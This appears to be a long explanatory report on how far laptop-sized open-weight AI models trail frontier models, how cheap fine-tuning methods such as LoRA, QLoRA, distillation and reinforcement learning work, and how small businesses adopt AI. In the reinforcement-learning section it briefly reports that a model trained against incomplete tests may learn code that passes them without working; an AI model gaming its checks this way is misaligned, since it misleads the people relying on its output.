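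Raschka's figures also give a minimum for the laptop lag. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached a score of 323 in June, so on 3 December that score was 177 days behind the frontier. Hosted models must have reached the lower score of 300 by then too, so the best laptop models trail by at least 177 days, or about six months. Raschka points out that Anthropic and its rivals may have had private models at that level even earlier.

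These scores apply when the user sets no limit on the model's reasoning. In the November figures, Qwen3.8 27B scored 303 at its highest reasoning setting, 290 at medium, 283 at low and 262 with reasoning off. At the highest setting, it took 28.8 minutes to complete a task on the Intelligence Index when hosted at 64 tokens a second. At the 20.5 tokens a second that Qiu and colleagues measured on a laptop, the same task would take about an hour and a half. People who follow Willison's advice to start with low or no reasoning get noticeably weaker performance than the headline score reflects.

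Even with reasoning off, a laptop model may trail the frontier by less than a year. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B scored 37 with reasoning off on the version of its index then in use, five points less than with reasoning on. That roughly matched the highest scores of frontier reasoning models less than a year earlier, and it took a quarter of the tokens.

### The best open-weight models are not laptop models

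News reports often say that open-weight models trail the frontier by three or four months, which is roughly right for the largest ones. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the most capable open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its combined measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raschka put the leading open-weight model in December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so at four bits it would need about 660 GB of memory, five times as much as the best-equipped MacBook Pro has.

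Smaller models lag further behind the frontier on Epoch's index. A hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is small enough for a 32 GB laptop, scored about 145 after its release in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147. The Qwen model was therefore at least ten months behind, more than twice the average lag for open-weight models of any size. This estimate is rough because Epoch's margin of error puts the Qwen score between 141 and 151.

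The lag also grows between releases. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind the first hosted model to reach the same score. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. An average over several months is therefore more informative than a launch-day figure.

Single releases also make it hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a calculation based on the Intelligence Index, the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. But DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model a month after V3, and by Raschka's count R1 was 130 days behind. Open-weight models therefore appear to be catching up much more slowly if the trend starts with R1 instead of V3.

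### What the tests miss

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also train on similar problems and keep whichever changes raise the score. Both make a model look better on the test than it is at other work, even when no one is being dishonest.

In 2026 the best open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions are kept secret, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. These figures come from about 110 comparisons across 17 benchmarks. Each comparison measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open-weight model passing it. The lag on private tests has grown since January 2025.

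Private tests may somewhat overstate the lag. Some are only partly private, and developers of closed models had access to material from at least one. Testers also often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Still, private tests are probably the better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. If the lag grows by the same proportion for laptop models as for larger ones, 6 to 12 months on public tests would become roughly 11 to 22 months on private tests. This is an extrapolation, because the comparisons did not treat laptop models separately.

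Benchmark scores usually describe the full-precision model, but Kurt's tests of a small Llama suggested that a 4-bit copy loses little. Migdał (2026), in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, spent about $3,000 on rented chips to check whether this holds for Qwen3.8 27B. The 4-bit copy matched the original on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, on an instruction-following test, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming and command-line tasks. The 2-bit copy did worse on the science and programming tests. The 1-bit copy scored close to chance on the science questions, and longer reasoning made its answers worse.

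With only 89 tasks, chance alone can shift a score by several points, so the 4-bit copy might have a small weakness that the test missed. The Hugging Face article estimates that models typically lose one to three index points at four bits, which would be consistent with Migdał's results. That loss is smaller than the difference between medium and low reasoning.

Migdał's full-precision results also matched Qwen's published scores, which shows that Qwen reported them accurately but not whether it trained the model with these tests in mind. On Terminal-Bench, even the 2-bit copy performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models available in April 2026, which would be a lag of only four months. People who use these models for work tend to be less impressed. Ellis (2026), who runs a small software company, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different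 tool* that earlier local Qwen models were useful but got stuck in loops and made things up, so they could not work unsupervised.

Small models do worst on long tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. It has to order stock, set prices and remember what it has already done. The hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B finished with $463, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. The best model finished with $16,843. Mistakes do more damage in a long task than on an exam question because the model keeps building on them. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from errors, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

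Factual knowledge is another weak point. A model running offline can recall only what its weights contain, and a small model has less room for obscure names, dates and figures. More reasoning can correct arithmetic mistakes, but it cannot recover a fact the model never stored. A combined index partly hides this weakness, because good scores in mathematics and programming can make up for poor recall. Users can compensate by giving the model the relevant documents, which works well for a company's own files but less well when nobody knows which document has the answer.

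### When the frontier moves faster

If frontier models start improving faster, laptop models can stay six months behind while the gap in ability widens.

Epoch's index gives a rough measure of this effect. The best score rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, then by about 14 points, to 173, in less than eight months. A model six months behind the frontier was about 7 points behind at the earlier pace and about 11 points behind at the later one.

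The index's scale is arbitrary, but its points can be related to the length of tasks a model can handle. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If that relationship still holds, a frontier model could handle tasks about two and a half times as long as a model six months behind it at the earlier pace, and more than four times as long at the later pace.

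Many uses, however, only require a model to reach a certain level of ability. Once a laptop model can sort a shop's invoices, it stays useful for that job no matter how far the frontier advances. The same applies to harmful uses. When a frontier model first gains a dangerous ability, the lag is a rough estimate of how much time there is to prepare before people can run a model with that ability at home. Hacking ability may spread at a different speed from general ability, so a later section covers it separately.

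### Why capability moves to smaller models

The main reason is that developers have learned to get better performance from each parameter. They filter their training data more carefully and train small models on far more of it than they used to. They also train models to reason step by step, using problems whose answers a computer can check. Mixture-of-experts designs and better quantisation also let a given laptop run a larger model at a usable speed.

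Distillation adds to this because a small model can learn from answers that an expensive model has produced. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, for example, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a version of it trained on the outputs of the much larger R1, and that version scored 62% with the same number of parameters. Small models therefore depend partly on progress at the frontier, and their improvement might slow if frontier developers stopped publishing strong models or prevented others from copying their outputs.

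Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast training methods improve. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute as follows:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained each generation in much the same way. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e to the power of 1.77 is about 6. Developers therefore needed about one-sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability:

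compute needed after n years = compute needed today ÷ 6ⁿ

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. By this formula, a developer could have matched GPT-4 three years later with about 10²³ FLOP (2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 216), less than a fifth of what Meta used to train the largest LLaMA.

The factor of six is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50, mainly because the three Llama generations produce very different results. Compounding makes the difference much larger, as the GPT-4 example shows:

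| Annual gain | Based on | Compute to match GPT-4 after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Llama 2 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6 times | average of the three | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 20 times | Llama 3.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |

After three years, the highest figure in the table is 125 times the lowest. Ho and colleagues also assumed that the gain is the same for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to check.

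The formula describes the compute needed to train a model, not the memory needed to run it. A developer who needs less compute can make the model smaller, train it on less data, or both. Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models, because some of the compute behind them went into training their teacher models. The compute needed to reach a given level may therefore fall faster than sixfold a year for someone who can download a strong model and train a new one on its outputs.

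## How a model is specialised with little data and little money

Most people who want a specialised model start from a general one that somebody else has trained. Adapting an 8-billion-parameter model with a small dataset takes about a millionth of the computation used to train the original. A good laptop can do it overnight, and a rented data-centre chip can do it in less than an hour. These figures are for one successful run and exclude training the original model, failed runs and the work of finding good examples.

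### LoRA trains a small add-on

A language model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original matrix W alone and learning a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

new weights = W + B × A

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is a full 4,096 by 4,096 correction, but training adjusts only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, one for every 128 in W. The correction is less flexible because each of its rows has to be a mixture of the 16 rows in A. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task requires only a few such patterns. In their tests, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning on four families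 of language model.

B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves the same until training begins. After training, the user can add the correction to W, and the model then runs as fast as the original. Subtracting the correction restores the original W.

The main saving is in memory. Full fine-tuning needs about 12 bytes for each weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (how the error changes when the weight does) and 8 for two running averages that steady the adjustments. LoRA needs the gradients and averages only for the add-on. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the memory needed from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. At rank 4, with corrections to only some of the matrices, the add-on was a 35 MB file.

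LoRA still has to hold the original model in memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduces that memory too, by quantising the frozen weights to four bits and training a 16-bit add-on. Four bits allow 16 values, which are spaced more closely near zero, where most weights are. During training, the program unpacks each compressed matrix when it needs it, calculates how the error depends on the add-on's matrices, A and B, and changes only A and B. Full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model takes more than 780 GB. QLoRA fine-tuned a model of that size in under 48 GB, the memory of one workstation card. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the compressed weights take about 5 GB and the add-on 26 MB, so even an ordinary laptop has room for both.

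The largest model that Dettmers and colleagues made this way, Guanaco 65B, was trained on about 9,000 conversations in 24 hours on a single card. The paper reports that it reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's level on a set of test questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. That figure is flattering, because in head-to-head comparisons with the same judge, GPT-4 itself rated 326 points higher on the Elo scale used in chess, so Guanaco would win about 13% of their matches. Guanaco's base model, the original LLaMA, was also out of date within two months of the paper, when Meta released Llama 2.

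### Thirteen hours for 10 million tokens

Of the six FLOP that training takes per parameter per token, two calculate the model's output, two pass the error back through the network, and two work out how to change each weight. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, or some 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, therefore takes

6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

At 10 trillion operations a second, that would take about 13 hours. LoRA never changes the original weights, so it skips nearly all of the last step. It therefore needs about two-thirds as much computation and would finish in about nine hours.

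The high-end M4 Max laptop that Qiu and colleagues tested reached 14 trillion operations a second, but real training seldom comes close to a chip's maximum. At 5 trillion, full fine-tuning would take more than a day for one pass through the data, and three passes would triple that. One of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, at a realistic 400 trillion, would finish one pass in 20 minutes. That would cost about $1 at the early-2026 price of about $3 an hour given by *nanochat*, a project described below.

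### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on fairly small tasks, which left open how well it would work on larger ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized datasets the two did equally well, provided that LoRA corrected every layer. Hu and colleagues had corrected only the attention layers, and many users copied them, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this gives clearly worse results, even with the same number of trained weights.

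LoRA falls behind when the dataset contains more information than the add-on can store. Networks can store about two bits per weight, and memorising ordinary text takes at most about one bit per token. A rank-16 add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has around 44 million weights, so it can store roughly 88 million bits. That is easily enough for the 10 million tokens in the example above, but not for a billion. LoRA therefore works well for teaching a model a task or a style but poorly for teaching it a whole new field or language.

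LoRA worked best when each adjustment was about ten times as large as in full fine-tuning, so someone who reuses the settings from full fine-tuning may wrongly conclude that LoRA does not work. Processing many examples at once also worsened LoRA's results more than those of full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Tinker, a hosted service that manages the hardware while customers fine-tune large models (*Fine-Tuning Simplified*). But others can check the findings, because Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to repeat the experiments with free software.

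### Distillation: s1 and its 1,000 examples

A larger model can write the examples that fine-tuning needs. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such examples to train an ordinary model to reason at length before answering. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics contests and examinations, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each.

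They then reduced the set to 1,000 examples. They first removed examples with formatting errors, then every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They drew questions from these across 50 subjects, favouring those on which Gemini had reasoned longest. They did not require Gemini's answers to be correct, and only 53.6% were.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is about 7 chip-hours, which would cost about $21 at $3 per chip-hour. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems, rose from 8 correct answers to 15. It reached 17 when the program also stopped the model from finishing early and inserted the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work.

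| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting point | none | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1, 1,000 examples chosen at random | 1,000 | 36.7% | 52.0% |
| s1, selected examples | 1,000 | 50.0% | 57.6% |
| s1, all examples | 59,000 | 53.3% | 58.1% |
| s1, selected examples and "Wait" | 1,000 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
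| OpenAI o1-preview | undisclosed | 44.6% | 73.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | undisclosed | 74.4% | 77.3% |

Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, 56 times as many as s1, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem. In this range, careful selection mattered far more than quantity. Much more data did help. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen learned from 800 times as many examples as s1 and beat it by 16 points on AIME.

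s1 beat o1-preview, an earlier version of OpenAI's o1, at contest mathematics but scored 14 points lower on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. It was well behind the full o1 on both, although news reports presented it as a rival to o1 for less than $50. By July 2025 EXAONE 4.0, a model of the same size as s1, had reached 74% on GPQA Diamond.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the 1,000 examples taught the model little. They think the base model had already learned to reason from the large amount of reasoning in its original training data, and that fine-tuning got it to use this ability. If they are right, the method works only when the base model is already strong, and it would do little to add a skill that the base model lacks.

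### Reinforcement learning with answers a program can check

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so nobody has to write example answers. The method is cheap when a program can mark each attempt, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the correct one or by running code against tests.

Suppose a model tries the same problem eight times and gets it right twice. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, so the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 points by which they beat the average, and the tokens in the other six slightly less likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. A model must therefore be able to solve some of the problems before training starts.

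The training data can be simple. One experiment in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 500 school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and laying out the reasoning and answer in the required format earned another 0.1. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models trained this way learn effective patterns of reasoning that nobody programmed in.

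LoRA suits this method especially well because the add-on has little information to store. Each attempt receives a single mark, which carries about one bit of information however long the answer is. Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which makes 320,000 bits at most. Even a rank-1 add-on for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million weights, and it did as well as full fine-tuning.

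Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts. If each is 500 tokens long, 320,000 attempts come to 160 million tokens. A laptop generating 100 tokens a second, about the limit for a model of this size at four bits, would need 18 days to generate them one at a time. A rented H100 can generate hundreds of attempts at once and would probably finish them all in about half a day for around $40. Models that reason for thousands of tokens per problem cost many times more. Serious projects also use more problems. The training set for *K2-Think* (2025) had nearly 92,000, covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables.

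It is less clear how small a model can be and still learn to use a search tool this way. Nearly all published results on that task are for models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

The need for automatic marking also rules out many tasks, because no program can reliably decide whether a condolence letter is tactful or a business plan is sound. *SARL* (2026) calls this dependence on automatic marking a bottleneck. Even where marking is possible, training rewards whatever the marking program accepts. If the tests for a piece of code are incomplete, the model may learn to write code that passes them but does not work.

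### Training a tiny model from scratch

A specialised model can be trained from scratch instead of adapted from a general one. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a puzzle solver with about 7 million parameters, roughly one four-thousandth as many as Qwen3.8 27B. It receives a puzzle as a grid and returns a completed grid, but cannot read or write text.

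The network's file stores only two layers, which the network reuses many times. It holds a current answer and a set of intermediate numbers. In each round, it updates the intermediate numbers six times and then the answer once. Three rounds make up one step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. The calculation can therefore be as deep as that of a network with 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers.

| Puzzle | Training data | Hardware and time | Accuracy |
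|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudoku | 1,000 puzzles, 1,000 shuffled copies of each | one L40S chip, under 36 hours | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 1,000 mazes, 8 rotated or mirrored copies of each | four L40S chips, under 24 hours | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 960 tasks, 1,000 altered copies of each | four H100 chips, about 3 days | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,280 tasks, 1,000 altered copies of each | four H100 chips, about 3 days | 7.8% |

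ARC-AGI is a family of tests in which the solver works out a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Each ARC-AGI run cost around $860 at $3 an hour. The Sudoku run used a cheaper chip and probably cost less than $50.

The tiny model beat several famous ones. On ARC-AGI-1, DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0%, but xAI's Grok 4 had already reached 66.7%. DeepSeek R1 solved none of the Sudokus. The comparison favours the tiny model, which had trained on a thousand Sudokus of the same kind. For ARC-AGI, it learned a separate set of numbers for every puzzle, including those in the test, so it would need further training before it could attempt a new one.

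At test time, the model attempts 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and gives the most common answer. This adds 10.75 points on ARC-AGI-1 compared with a single attempt, according to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025). The scores in the table are for public puzzles. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the test, tried the model's predecessor on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% instead of the reported 41%.

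Others soon did better on ARC-AGI-2. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports that the same design scored about 15% after twice as much training on more puzzles. According to ARC Prize, by the end of 2025 the winner of the annual contest had reached 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a general model, had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. The idea has remained popular with researchers. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, from November 2026, discusses at least seven related designs.

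Training a model that can hold a conversation takes far more data. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote nanochat to show every stage of the process in about 8,000 lines of code. The first version, from October 2025, had 561 million parameters and trained on about 24 GB of web text, then on about 590,000 example conversations, exam questions and mathematics problems, as Willison reported. Training took four hours on eight rented H100 chips and cost about $100.

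The project then became a race to match GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy matched it in three hours for $73. By March the record was two hours and $48, mostly because a contributor had switched to a better dataset. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* attributes the overall fall in cost to better chips, software, training methods and data. The cost fell about 2.6-fold a year, which is slower than the sixfold yearly gain Ho and colleagues estimated from training methods alone, although their estimate is very uncertain.

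GPT-2 performs very poorly by 2026 standards. Karpathy compares talking to the $48 model to talking to a kindergartener, and K2 Horizon 3.7B, which is free to download and runs on an 8 GB laptop, is far better. Repeating the run on a laptop is also impractical, because it takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 46 days at 10 trillion operations a second. Nanochat has a laptop version that finishes in less than an hour, but it trains a much smaller model, and Karpathy warns that the results are weak.

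Training from scratch therefore makes sense for learning how models work, or for problems that look nothing like ordinary text. Besides puzzles, such problems include modelling molecules and genomes, which a later section covers.

### Specialised small models against frontier models

A small model is most likely to succeed when the task is narrow, the answers have a fixed form and thousands of examples are available. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested such a case. The model had to read a sentence with two marked names and choose the relationship between them from a list, such as "born in" or "employed by". They used QLoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on up to 200,000 examples. Fine-tuning took about 16 hours on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card.

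On seven general datasets, the small model averaged 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false relationships. GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66. On biographies, where humans had checked the labels, the best small model scored 0.92 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83.

Several details make the gap look larger than it is. The frontier models were given no examples and ran at their default reasoning effort. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the expected label exactly. Datasets also have their own conventions, which a model can learn from thousands of examples but can hardly infer from a list of labels. The small models had their largest lead on a set of fiction that GPT-4o had labelled, so they may have partly learned GPT-4o's way of labelling. Still, a business that wants documents sorted by its own conventions has much the same problem, which fine-tuning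 solved here.

Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, found a similar lead with a larger model. The task was to sort documents into seven categories, such as medical records, passwords and harmless files. Qwen 3.5 27B, fine-tuned with LoRA on 78,358 samples, got 95.0% right, compared with 75.4% to 79.9% for commercial models from three companies. Training used eight A100 data-centre chips, but the finished model runs on a Mac with 32 GB of memory.

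Fine-tuning explains only part of this lead. The same Qwen model scored 86.3% before fine-tuning, more than any of the commercial models. It is unlikely to be the better model overall, so the shared instructions probably suited it better. The 1,000 test documents were also artificial, and GPT-4 had written more than half of the training data. More reassuringly, the fine-tuned model got 93.8% right on a second test drawn mostly from real documents, although that test covered only four of the seven categories.

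Other reported wins are weaker evidence. In *AlignTune* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored 0.27 at replying to bank customers, while GPT-5 scored 0.01. The score measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply, so a correct answer in different words scores close to zero. *Exstill* (2026) cites an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed a 402-billion-parameter one at choosing the right software tool from a library of more than ten thousand. The result is plausible because the task is narrow, but the paper promotes a chip for running small models.

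Small models do worse when the task varies or requires several steps of reasoning. A fine-tuned model may also rely on superficial clues, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. For example, it might mark every document containing the word "password" as dangerous, even a manual on choosing one. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning is often not enough to prevent this. Dobrovolskyi tried to counter it by adding 6,400 difficult cases to the original data, including safe documents that looked dangerous and dangerous ones that looked safe.

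### What the headline prices leave out

The prices in this table assume $3 an hour for an H100 and $1 for a 48 GB workstation card.

| Model | Final run | Cost of that run | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 65B | one workstation card, 24 hours | about $24 | the original LLaMA, over 1,000 other fine-tuned models |
| s1 | 16 H100s, 26 minutes | about $21 | the original Qwen, Gemini's 59,000 answers, a 394-hour comparison run |
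| Tiny Recursive Model, ARC-AGI | four H100s, 3 days | about $860 | rejected designs |
| nanochat, March 2026 | eight H100s, 2 hours | $48 | months of experiments by Karpathy and others |
| Christou and Tsoumakas' 0.5B model | one gaming card, 16 hours | $1 to $2 of electricity | the original Qwen, the card, about 630 hours of other runs |

The largest omitted cost by far is training the original model. Qwen trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost roughly $7 million on rented H100s, over 300,000 times as much as the s1 run. Whoever fine-tunes the model does not pay this, because Qwen gives the weights away, but cheap specialised models still depend on some company with a large budget continuing to publish general ones.

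Failed and exploratory runs add a smaller expense. Christou and Tsoumakas' best small model accounts for only 2 or 3% of the computing time in their study, and Jolicoeur-Martineau lists half a dozen ideas that made the Tiny Recursive Model worse or did not help. Someone who follows a published recipe avoids many of these runs, but a first attempt on new data seldom works, so a realistic budget allows for ten or twenty. That many runs would cost $10 to $20 at $1 each, but $8,600 to $17,200 at $860 each.

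### Overfitting, forgetting and the shortage of good data

A model overfits when it learns the training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. This is especially likely with little data, because a large network can memorise a thousand examples. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's Sudoku tests, a four-layer network solved 79.5% of new puzzles, while a two-layer network with half as many weights solved 87.4%. Developers usually guard against overfitting by keeping some examples out of training, testing the model on them regularly and stopping when the score no longer improves.

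Forgetting is the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes weights that also serve other purposes, so a model trained to sort contracts may become worse at arithmetic or at following instructions. It can also lose some of its safeguards, which the section on malicious actors covers. In Christou and Tsoumakas' tests, one model with 3 billion parameters stopped producing usable labels after training on a mixture of news and fiction, until they switched off its reasoning mode. LoRA tends to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Mixing some general examples into the training data also helps, and a user who keeps the LoRA add-on separate can remove it for other work.

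Data is usually harder to get than computing power. Dettmers and colleagues found that 9,000 well-written conversations produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a larger collection. In the s1 experiments, a model trained on 1,000 selected examples solved four more problems out of 30 than one trained on 1,000 random examples. The better data took a lot of work in both cases. Volunteers wrote the conversations, and Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples from 59,000 questions.

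Altering existing examples is a cheap way to get more training data when the rules of a task allow it. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku gives another valid Sudoku, and changes like this can turn 1,000 puzzles into a million. This doesn't work for invoices or medical notes. A larger model can write artificial examples, but the small model then learns the larger one's mistakes too, and the artificial examples may be tidier than real documents.

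The alternative is to pay people to label the documents. If a clerk takes two minutes per document and costs $20 an hour, 10,000 labelled documents cost about $6,700, while the fine-tuning run that uses them costs about $1.

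## Small businesses and students: who uses local models and what holds others back

Most small businesses and students who use AI rely on a hosted service, usually a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Running a model locally is worthwhile mainly for firms that process a lot of text or have to keep it private. For most others, a hosted service costs less and gives better answers.

### What the official surveys count

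Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The loan marketplace LendingTree broke down the May figures by size:

| Employees | Used AI in the past two weeks | Expect to within six months |
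|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| 10 to 19 | 19.4% | 23.0% |
| 20 to 49 | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| 50 to 99 | 25.8% | 30.4% |
| 100 to 249 | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| 250 or more | 37.3% | 42.6% |

Use grew over those months among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows a similar gap in August. JPMorganChase found that 10% of small businesses founded in 2025 had adopted an AI service within six months, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years to reach that level.

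The Census Bureau also sent businesses a longer set of questions over the winter. About 117,000 replied, roughly 10% of those asked (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Most firms with AI used it in only one to three business functions, such as marketing or IT. The most common tasks for text-generating AI were writing or editing (85%), looking up information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). A good laptop model can do much of this work, so the models' limits are probably not the main reason so few small firms run one.

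Other surveys give far higher figures. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 76% of the small businesses surveyed use AI, although only 14% have fully built it into their core operations. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* puts the share at about 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Part of the difference comes from the Census Bureau's method, which gives a shop with two staff the same weight as a company with thousands and counts a firm that last used AI a month ago as a non-user. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting firms by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%. The rest probably comes from differences in who answered and what they regarded as using AI.

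In the European Union, 20% of businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) reports that 11% of small firms, 21% of medium-sized firms and 41% of large firms in the EU used AI in 2024. The EU figures exclude businesses with fewer than 10 employees, so they are not directly comparable with the American ones.

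None of these headline figures separates local models from hosted ones. A bakery whose owner pastes letters into ChatGPT and an engineering firm that runs a model on its own server each count as one business using AI.

### Who uses open-weight models

*U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports a poll of 516 owners and senior managers at American technology companies with up to 250 employees. ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, commissioned the poll. Of those using AI in August 2025, 20% used "open-source/local models", compared with 86% for ChatGPT. Among firms building AI products, 27% used such models.

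Even these figures probably overstate local use. The category includes firms that use open-weight models through a hosted service, and technology companies have more of the necessary skills than restaurants or law offices do. If one in five AI-using firms with fewer than five employees also used an open or local model, that would be about 4% of all firms that size (0.20 × 19%). The true share in 2025 was probably lower, though it may have risen since because laptop models have improved.

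Open-weight models accounted for 58% of American use on OpenRouter in August 2026, up from 10% a year earlier, according to The Star's *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (2026). But all of this use is hosted rather than local, and OpenRouter's customers choose between models for each job, which most small businesses do not do.

Pinterest's chief executive told investors that open-weight models cost the company less than 8% of what comparable proprietary ones would, according to Semafor's *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots*. Pinterest fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen on its own data, which takes staff that small firms seldom have. Small firms can still benefit from open-weight models without running them themselves, because many companies can host the same model and compete on price.

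Most small businesses seem content with a chatbot for now. Bluehost, which sells websites to small businesses, found that 73% of those it surveyed used ChatGPT, while AI tools for marketing, accounting and sales were each used by fewer than 12%. Only 56% paid for any AI tool, so the rest had no AI spending that a local model could reduce.

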